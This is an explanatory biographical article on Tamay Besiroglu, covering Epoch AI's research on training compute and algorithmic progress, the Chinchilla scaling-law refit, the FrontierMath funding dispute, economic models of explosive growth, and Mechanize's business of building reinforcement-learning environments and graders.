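# Tamay Besiroglu: from Epoch AI to Mechanize

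## Epoch AI and the measurement of AI training, 2022 to January 2025

Tamay Besiroglu is a researcher and company founder who studies how fast AI is progressing and how it affects the economy. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI systems and uses it to forecast their development, and he helped lead it until 2025. He then left with several colleagues to start Mechanize, which sells simulated workplaces for training AI models and aims to automate all paid work. People who fear advanced AI objected, and some complained that research at a neutral institute had ended up serving a start-up. Much of that research was about how much of AI's progress comes from using more computing power and how much comes from using it better.

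Before Epoch, Besiroglu worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, led strategy at the forecasting site Metaculus, consulted for the UK government and did research at MIT's Future Tech Lab, according to Epoch AI's launch announcement. The announcement lists a founding team of seven: Jaime Sevilla as director, Besiroglu as associate director, and Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Sevilla still described Besiroglu as co-founder and associate director in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), written after Besiroglu left.

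The founders set out to track trends in machine learning and build quantitative forecasts, including the models of economic growth that Besiroglu later worked on. By 2025 Epoch was also tracking chips and supercomputers, writing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), evaluating models and selling consultancy. Sevilla called Epoch "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for society, and it takes no positions on policy.

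Most of Epoch AI's funding came from philanthropy. According to Epoch's published list of funders, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $1.96 million in June 2022 and had given about $13.2 million in total by the end of 2024. Individual donors gave much less. Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in 2023, and Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch also did paid work for the UK government and for AI companies, including OpenAI.

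### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers estimate it with two methods that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez introduced in 2018. One is to calculate the number of operations from the model's design. For a language model, this is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameters.

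For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model it presented in 2022, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion parameters, so this was about 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion and by 1.4 trillion gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other way uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Suppose a developer had 1,000 chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed. A run the size of Chinchilla's would then take about 57 days. The inputs are often hard to obtain, because developers may publish neither the size of a model nor the length of its training.

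Six of Epoch's seven founders had applied these methods to the history of the field a few months before the organisation opened. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. Besiroglu was the fourth of the six authors. They divided the record into three eras:

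| Era | Systems fitted | Doubling time (range) | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5-fold |
| Deep Learning, 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3-fold |
| Large-Scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3-fold |

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After that, training compute grew far faster than chips improved. The change in growth rate is clear, and it is almost the same if the second era starts in 2012 instead.

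The third era is much less certain. It begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and consists of large companies' systems, which used a hundred to a thousand times as much compute as their contemporaries. Sevilla and colleagues chose these systems by intuition, then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice. When they fitted 19 large systems instead of 16, the upper end of the range for the doubling time rose from 17 months to nearly 26. They allowed that the apparent slowdown might be noise, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between large and regular systems at all. If the trends in the table continued, ordinary systems would catch up with the large ones in about a decade, which is another reason not to rely on the third row.

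Amodei and Hernandez had found, from 15 systems, that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems and found that growth had nearly stalled after 2018. Sevilla and colleagues reconciled the two findings by arguing that both analyses had fitted a single trend to two different populations of systems. That is plausible, but only if the large systems really are a separate population.

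### How much came from better methods

AI models improve through algorithmic progress as well as through more compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), joint first authors Ho and Besiroglu and their colleagues tried to measure how fast it happens.

They collected published results for more than 400 language models on three old collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Their starting point was the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper:

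L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters (N) and more text (D). Ho and colleagues added time to this law by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that one parameter in a 2022 model may be equivalent to several in a 2014 model. If newer models perform better than the law predicts for their size and data, Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to better methods. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

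The authors tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on data held out of the fit. Using their preferred version, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pooling the ten best versions widened the interval for the halving time to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

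Even so, compute had mattered more. Between 2014 and 2023, by these estimates, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. A separate calculation averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By that measure, scale accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%.

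The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues observed no saving even half that large in their data, and they warned that some innovations may help only at large scale. The estimate also counts better training text as better methods, because the fit cannot separate the two. It excludes anything done to a model after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

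The warning about scale turned out to matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by only about 7.9-fold at a very small scale (about 10¹⁵ FLOP). At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the measured efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's share at about a fifth. If the newer figure is right, progress came in rare jumps, and it is misleading to describe it as a smooth halving of the required compute every eight months.

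Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress have gone up. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced text prediction with a single capability score that combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then used families of Meta's Llama models, each trained to one recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay fixed. They attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls six-fold each year, but the plausible range runs from 1 to 50 because the estimate depends on three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives four-fold and Llama 3.1 twenty-fold. Six-fold is still within the interval from 2024, near its top.

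*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, puts the yearly saving much higher, at 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. But it measures a different quantity, which includes post-training and tracks how little compute later developers need to match a level that someone has already reached. If the first model to reach that level used compute inefficiently, the later saving looks enormous.

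By late 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that outsiders generally guess too high, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also credited algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability. The 2024 finding that scale mattered more concerned pre-training up to 2023, so it does not conflict with his account, but it should not be assumed to hold today. His claim that outsiders guess too high also casts doubt on outside estimates of training compute. Regulators have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for oversight, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵.

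Loss also has limits as a measure. In the same week, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards what scored well. Both of Besiroglu's 2024 papers measured only the first stage, and his later company, Mechanize, sells material for RL.

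### Refitting Chinchilla

In April 2024, Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch reported that the published constants in the equation Ho and colleagues had borrowed were wrong. Ho and colleagues had estimated their own constants, so their result did not depend on the published ones, but other researchers were using them.

In the Chinchilla paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how large a model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models. Two of the methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The third, which fitted the scaling law to all the results at once, implied about 70.

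In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You set out to repeat the third method. Erdil and Barnett later founded Mechanize with Besiroglu. They did not have the original data, so the four rebuilt it from a chart in the original paper. They converted the paper's PDF into a format that stores every dot as a separate object, then read the model size and training compute from each dot's position and the loss from its colour. This gave them data on 245 models, five of which they set aside as outliers. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

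The published equation fitted these points badly. The new fit raised β, the exponent on data, from 0.285 to 0.366. The best model size grows with compute C as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of text grows as C^(1−a). Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a = 0.454, which implies that text should grow faster than model size. The new fit gives a = 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, which is consistent with one half. Model size and text should then grow at the same rate, and the ratio of text to model size stays near 20.

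The precision of the original estimates looked strangest. Hoffmann and colleagues had given *a* a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, and the refit's interval was about fifty times wider. Statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the published precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably had fewer than 500.

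The gap had two causes. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone puts one term of the equation off by about 13%. Correcting it closed most of the visible gap. The rest came from the fitting software. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, and the routine stopped before it had found the best fit. It also stopped early each time they refitted resampled data to measure uncertainty, so the estimates hardly varied and seemed far more certain than they were. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared, which considerably strengthened a case that had rested on colours read off a chart.

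The replication corrected the paper but strengthened the case for its practical advice. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later used Besiroglu's fitting code to examine another problem, an ambiguity of up to 15.2% in the parameter counts of the original models. The best ratio was still near 20. Such errors are generally hard to catch. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed for replication.

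### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's own work came under similar scrutiny less than a year later. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch reported at the time that existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of about 25%. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned OpenAI, but a fifth, which appeared the same day, included a line thanking the company for its support.

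A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set out the complaint in January 2025. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the FrontierMath benchmark. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email about the problems, so that nothing would leak to AI developers. Nobody had systematically told them that OpenAI was paying for the work, or that OpenAI would have access to most of the problems and solutions.

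Besiroglu replied under the post on Epoch's behalf, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that a laboratory was funding the work, and had not named the laboratory. He said the contract forbade disclosure until around the launch of o3, but did not treat that as an excuse. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness towards contributors a condition of the deal, because "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work."

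The contract was less restrictive than that reply suggested. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that the agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement, but never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

Besiroglu had written about a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen and that Epoch could use to check the company's scores. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still developing that set. The clarification described 300 problems that OpenAI had commissioned and owned, and a set of 50, not yet final, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu had posted a further apology on Twitter by January 24, according to a timeline kept by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism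 Forum.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters thought the promise didn't address the main danger, which was that a company that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try many small variations of a model and keep whichever scores best, without training on the questions. These commenters believed that some contributors had taken part to help the world notice dangerous abilities, but had instead given one laboratory a better tool for producing them. Another commenter agreed that Epoch had made a mistake, but guessed that the benefit of informing the public outweighed any acceleration of AI development. Glazer believed that the o3 score was legitimate, but added that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

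Critics outside the forums put more of the blame on OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in remarks that Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune*. He wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch. In June 2025 Sevilla conceded that Epoch had revealed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked, and that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the company's FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and name their funders before release.

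## Economic models of automation and forecasts of its pace, 2022 to 2025

While at Epoch, Besiroglu also studied what would happen to the economy if AI could do the work that people do now. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether the world economy could then grow about ten times faster than it does today. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, so that a rebound from a disaster would not count.

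### Labour from a factory

Economists often describe production with an equation such as this one:

Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A is productivity, which rises as people find better ways of doing things. The exponents here are round numbers for illustration. Erdil and Besiroglu used 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour.

Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, a rise of about 32%, so an economy would need 5.7 times as much capital to double its output. Investment comes out of output, so as output falls behind the capital stock, growth from investment gradually stops. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but the number of people grows slowly, however much an economy invests. If AI systems could do the work, investment would buy labour as well as machines, and output could keep doubling at the same pace.

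That would be fast growth, but not yet accelerating growth. For acceleration the argument relies on ideas. Some output pays for research, which raises A, although new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote this as

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is spending on research. The ratio r = λ/φ measures how well research pays. They took a value of about 0.32 for the US economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In the long run, doubling research spending then raises productivity by 2^0.32, or about 25%.

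Let d be the sum of the exponents on everything that investment can increase. In this model, growth accelerates if r + d is greater than 1. Today investment can increase only capital, so with the exponents above, r + d is 0.72. If AI can replace labour, d rises to 1 and r + d to 1.32. Each doubling of capital and labour then raises output about 2.5-fold, because productivity rises too, and the next doubling takes roughly four-fifths of the time. Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite by a fixed date, which is impossible in a real economy. The more useful result is that growth still accelerates if d falls short of 1, as long as it is above 0.68.

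The same theory fits some of the historical record. Economic growth sped up while more output fed more people, who had more ideas. It stopped speeding up in the 20th century as population growth slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu conceded that the data for distant centuries are disputed and that some economists think institutions mattered more.

Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, about $15,000 of hardware could match the computation of a human brain if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, the economy would reach 30% growth by investing a fifth of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. They expected chip prices to fall enough to make up the difference. The calculation also assumes software as efficient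 as the brain and leaves out the cost of robots.

Besiroglu gave a shorter version of this argument in April 2025, when he and Erdil appeared on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in Mechanize. He said that if an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost about $30,000, could do the work of someone earning $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself within a year, and the economy might double in about the same time.

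The third argument in the 2023 paper allows for incomplete automation. If AI took over 90% of tasks and all workers moved to the remaining 10%, output would rise 100-fold, under a mid-range assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this the weakest of the three arguments, partly because it treats AI labour as practically unlimited. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

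### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth. They gave five a 10 to 33% chance each, and the other four 1 to 10%.

Regulation was in the first group. Large training runs are easy to spot, which helps regulators, but better algorithms make them cheaper every year, and a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the tight regulation of nuclear power. They also pointed out that England failed to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving between the 1780s and the 1840s. That is a weak precedent for rules that would restrict everyone, because England wanted to keep the new machines to itself. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that regulation still seemed the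 strongest objection, and that it was not unreasonable to put the chance of effective global coordination at 10 to 20%.

Some tasks, such as general physical work, might also stay hard to automate for decades. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that even pessimistic studies put the gap between AI's first visible economic effects and full automation at about ten orders of magnitude of training compute. They thought developers would cross that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. The same rise in output over 35 years would average 30% growth a year. They added that growth would be concentrated near the end, because the last tasks to be automated would be the most valuable, each having limited what automating the others could achieve. Both replies assume that AI will eventually reach full automation.

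They rated physical limits among the weakest objections. By their figures, people use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and have built on 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output could grow 100-fold before either ran out, even without gains in efficiency. Shortages of land, energy or capital could still limit growth earlier for practical reasons, and they thought that objection more likely to hold.

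Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they defined as 33 to 66%, if AI becomes able to do nearly all work. They called any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. However, if the nine objections they rated were independent, and each had the middle probability of its range, the chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth would be about 24%, rather than even odds. They argued that the objections overlap, since several depend on how easily one task can replace another, which is unknown. That is reasonable, but they did not calculate the size of the overlap, so their overall estimate is a judgement.

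### More computers per scientist

Besiroglu had earlier studied a milder case, in which human scientists keep their jobs but work with much more computing power. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how much of each model's performance came from computing power and how much from its authors' skill. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on the authors' publication records.

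Their estimates imply that a laboratory using deep learning should spend 29 to 44% of its budget on computing. In most American science and engineering, capital equipment takes between 3 and 20%. This matters because investment can increase the number of computers much faster than the number of scientists. In their model, ideas grow in the long run at the rate

g = n·(β + γ)/(1 − β − θ)

where n is population growth, and β, γ and θ measure how strongly new ideas depend on capital, on scientists and on existing ideas. With θ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, the values they used for the wider economy, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles g.

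If all American research came to depend on computing as heavily as computer vision does, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4% a year, according to the paper's preferred estimate, compared with an average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021. That would be a large gain, but far below 30% a year, because people would still be doing the research.

The evidence comes from two tasks, labelling images and locating objects in them. The first alone implies productivity growth of 1.6 to 1.8%, and the second implies 3.1 to 3.9%, from only 40 observations. Both tasks have plenty of labelled data, and extra computing may help less where data are scarce, as in protein structure research. Besiroglu and colleagues expected that people in economically important fields would pay to produce the data they lacked.

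### The GATE model

In March 2025 Epoch published a model that combined these ideas with its work on training compute. *GATE* (2025) lists Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Besiroglu, Ho, Sevilla and Barnett as core contributors and credits Erdil with starting the project. Users choose the inputs, including how much compute full automation would require, the gap in difficulty between the easiest and hardest tasks, the returns to research on chips and algorithms, and how easily one task can substitute for another.

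The model then simulates a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and AI research. Part of the computing power trains larger models, which can do a greater share of tasks. The rest runs digital workers on the tasks AI can already do. Output rises, and the planner reinvests some of it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announced a model in which economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Investment in computing in the model can exceed a tenth of world output, about 50 times its level when the model was announced. Even under cautious assumptions, the simulated world has enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

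Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that with its default settings, the model put the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by the same growth figure. Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by making investors uncertain, letting rivals share the benefits of research, and stopping displaced workers from changing jobs. With all three changes, the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

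The *GATE* paper could not explain why real investors were spending so much less than its model's planner. It took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but allowed that investors might see something the model leaves out. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the model leaves out possible shortages of training data, competition between companies, and wages or prices that could be checked against real ones. It also lets software replace manual workers without the cost of a robot. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI too, but that omission counts against this explanation. Epoch AI advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description and not as precise predictions.

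### How soon

The founders did not share the model's default timetable. Asked by Patel when AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does, Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu was "a little bit more bullish" and took off five years, or 20%, which puts his date at about 2040. Barnett and Erdil had debated their own differences a month earlier in an Epoch podcast, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*

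Besiroglu based his reasoning on training compute, which had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over about ten years. AI had gained a major ability, such as game playing, language or abstract reasoning, with roughly every three orders of magnitude. He thought a complete AI remote worker might also need to stay coherent over long projects, act independently and understand images and sound as people do. But he expected room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before computing took up a sizeable share of world output, which would yield about one more major ability at the old rate. This estimate is rough because it depends on what qualifies as a major ability and does not separately account for better algorithms.

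Patel objected that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling every seven months. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If the trend held, models would be doing month-long or even year-long tasks by 2030. Erdil answered that METR's tasks were compact and had clear scores, whereas real research involves vague instructions and huge codebases.

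Besiroglu had questioned METR's measure in March 2025 by comparing it with chess. Chess engines beat grandmasters who spend hours on a game, so their horizon is long when measured in human time, but they can't do any other job. In the interview he said that people who excel at such things tend to be capable in other ways too, but that this link is much weaker in AI. He said he would change his mind if a model could finish an unfamiliar video game released after its training, or if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion.

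### Could software improve itself?

Many people who expect AI sooner believe it only has to automate AI research. In a software-only takeoff, automated researchers improve the algorithms, which lets the same compute run more of them, and they improve the algorithms further. This would not require more chips, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Patel put this case to the founders and cited an informal survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress.

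Besiroglu accepted the logic but doubted the numbers. He said estimates of the returns to software research were ambiguous, even assuming that researchers' effort is the only input, because they were compatible with both acceleration and steady exponential growth. He also thought experiments, which need hardware, were probably a bottleneck. Traditional software had improved by about 30% a year, roughly in step with chips, and progress in AI algorithms sped up when training compute grew faster. Major advances tended to come from laboratories with many chips, and several of those advances, including the transformer, were ways of using more computing power.

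This evidence is inconclusive because the laboratories with the most chips also employ many of the best researchers. Patel also pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less compute. The later finding that the biggest algorithmic savings appear only at large scale supports Besiroglu, since researchers can hardly discover such savings on small machines. A proper test would greatly increase research effort while holding compute fixed. Besiroglu acknowledged that this rarely happens and called the existing data "really quite poor". He also said that if AI matched people by 2027, a software-only takeoff would be quite likely, because hardware would not have had time to increase much.

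Besiroglu expected most of the value of advanced AI to come from ordinary labour across the whole economy, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has imagined it as a country of geniuses in a data center. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which would leave out the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He thought the world lacked factories, supply chains and customers for new products more than it lacked good reasoning. Erdil added that research matters for growth, but less than scaling up labour and capital together.

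## Leaving Epoch to found Mechanize, and what the company sells, 2025 and 2026

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize on April 17, 2025, with the aim of enabling "the full automation of the economy". They based the company on the view that AI's main value will come from ordinary labour. In their launch statement (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they wrote that current models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans without going astray. Mechanize would build simulations of real jobs, in which models could learn to work with others, cope with interruptions and finish long tasks that have no clear measure of success.

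The founders called the potential market "absurdly large" because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. But a supplier of training material can expect to earn only a tiny part of those wages. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year, less than a fifty-thousandth of the world's wages, on RL environments, the simulated workplaces used to train models.

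The company listed its investors as Nat Friedman (a former chief executive of GitHub), Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison (of the payments company Stripe), Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. Some press reports also named Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but the company's page does not list him. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Barnett had left Epoch by the launch, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

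Besiroglu told TechCrunch that the company would start with office work, which needs no robots. He expected automation to raise wages, because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". That is possible while automation is partial, but full automation would leave no such roles. He added that people also receive rents, dividends and welfare payments, so they could be better off even if wages fell. The number of people this would help depends on who owns the machines and what governments pay out.

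### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, replied to Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Another user called the launch "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Epoch's independence was already in question because it had apologised three months earlier for its secrecy about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Critics also asked whether Mechanize would use Epoch's benchmarks and whether it would pay for them, which the launch statement did not address.

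Epoch did not immediately comment when *Fortune* asked, but it shared the announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. Sevilla said he would stay on as director. He wrote that he had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had since become more sceptical of the risks and on balance favoured faster development. He stressed that this was a personal view, that Epoch's staff disagreed among themselves, and that people who fear AI relied heavily on Epoch's work. Defenders of the founders said Barnett had long argued in public against the usual case for AI risk, so nobody should have felt deceived.

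Some critics also said that donors who cared about AI safety had paid for the development of a start-up idea. Epoch's funding from such donors, above all Coefficient Giving, is well documented, and Epoch employed the founders while they studied the economics of automation. There is no comparable evidence that Coefficient Giving funded Mechanize, whose listed investors are all individuals. One critic who had made the charge later accepted that Coefficient Giving had not knowingly supported the company, and could not find evidence that the founders had been building its product at Epoch. The remaining link is indirect, in that grants helped pay the founders' salaries and they later built a business on ideas from their research there.

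A milder complaint was that Epoch's views might have changed after donors gave their money. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, and one commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change after fundraising should offer to return unspent money. But the donors had paid for data and forecasts, and Epoch had delivered them.

### How Mechanize makes a task

Mechanize sells its environments to AI laboratories and does not train models itself. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that the work was like "creating a very boring video game", a remark that also appears in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. An environment might contain a code repository, an email inbox, a chat program and a browser. Each task consists of a prompt with instructions for the model and a grader that scores the model's attempt.

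Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch's newsletter, wrote that laboratories use these scores to compare a model's many attempts at the same task. Training then strengthens whatever the better attempts had in common. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task, so several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a laboratory may drop the task for harder ones, so suppliers have to keep replacing their products as models improve.

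At Mechanize, one engineer handles each task from start to finish, usually in about a week. The engineer first looks for something the best current models do badly. New employees tend to underestimate the models, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. The best tasks are difficult in several ways at once. For instance, a model might have to question a simulated client at length to find a subtle fault in how a page displays.

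The next part is the grader, which usually combines two methods. Automatic tests run the model's code and check the results. They are reliable, but the prompt has to specify many details in advance so that the tests can check for them. A language model also judges the work against a list of criteria. It can accept solutions that nobody anticipated, but it may score the same work inconsistently.

Quality checks take the most time. The first version of a grader is rarely good enough, because it may be unfair, miss part of the work or be wrong. The engineer has models attempt the task, studies the records of what they did, corrects the grader and tries again. Finally, the engineer draws on many attempts to explain in detail why the best models fail, to show that they lack a real ability and that the task is not just badly designed.

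A useful failure might involve an ambiguous request. The model makes an important design decision without asking the people concerned, and chooses something they would not have approved. A human engineer who did that would also have done the job badly.

In another case the prompt included an instruction to "push its work to the main branch when done", meaning to save the finished code to the project's main version. The model made its own copy of the project and saved the code to that copy's main version. The grader checked only the original, found no change and gave a score of zero. Even if the model had solved the whole problem, training on that score would have discouraged everything it did.

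### The price of a task

A week of an engineer's time is expensive, while other suppliers generate tasks automatically or pay contractors to write them cheaply. In August 2025 the three founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories would come to prefer expensive tasks. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

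They started with the cost of the computing power a task uses. They expected a typical attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, five times the length they were seeing. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 model, each attempt would cost $7.50. A training run with 64 attempts at the task would cost $480, and if the laboratory used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400.

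When compute costs that much, a cheap task saves relatively little. Suppose a laboratory can choose between a $200 task and a better one for $2,000. If each needs $2,400 of compute, the totals are $2,600 and $4,400. The better task raises the total by only 69%, so it is worth buying if the model learns over 69% more from it. With the shorter attempts of August 2025, compute would cost $480 and the totals would be $680 and $2,480, so the model would have to learn more than 3.6 times as much from the better task. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends heavily on attempts getting longer.

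The conclusion also depends on the price of compute, and $15 per million tokens is probably too high because it includes the developer's profit. Erdil and colleagues used that price because a laboratory that trains a model can't sell the same computing time to customers, but this assumes that customers would have bought it. If the true cost were a third as high, the better task would have to teach the model 2.8 times as much. The founders also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Mechanize sells the expensive kind of task.

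Most prices were still below the predicted level when Barber and Denain asked, around the start of 2026. Their interviewees generally put a task at $200 to $2,000 and said $20,000 was possible but rare. Even $2,000 is low for the way Mechanize works. An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and finishes one task a week costs about $4,000 per task, before other expenses. To make a profit at that salary, the company would have to charge more than most of these prices or sell the same task to several laboratories. Non-exclusive sales are common in the industry, and two founders of environment companies said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

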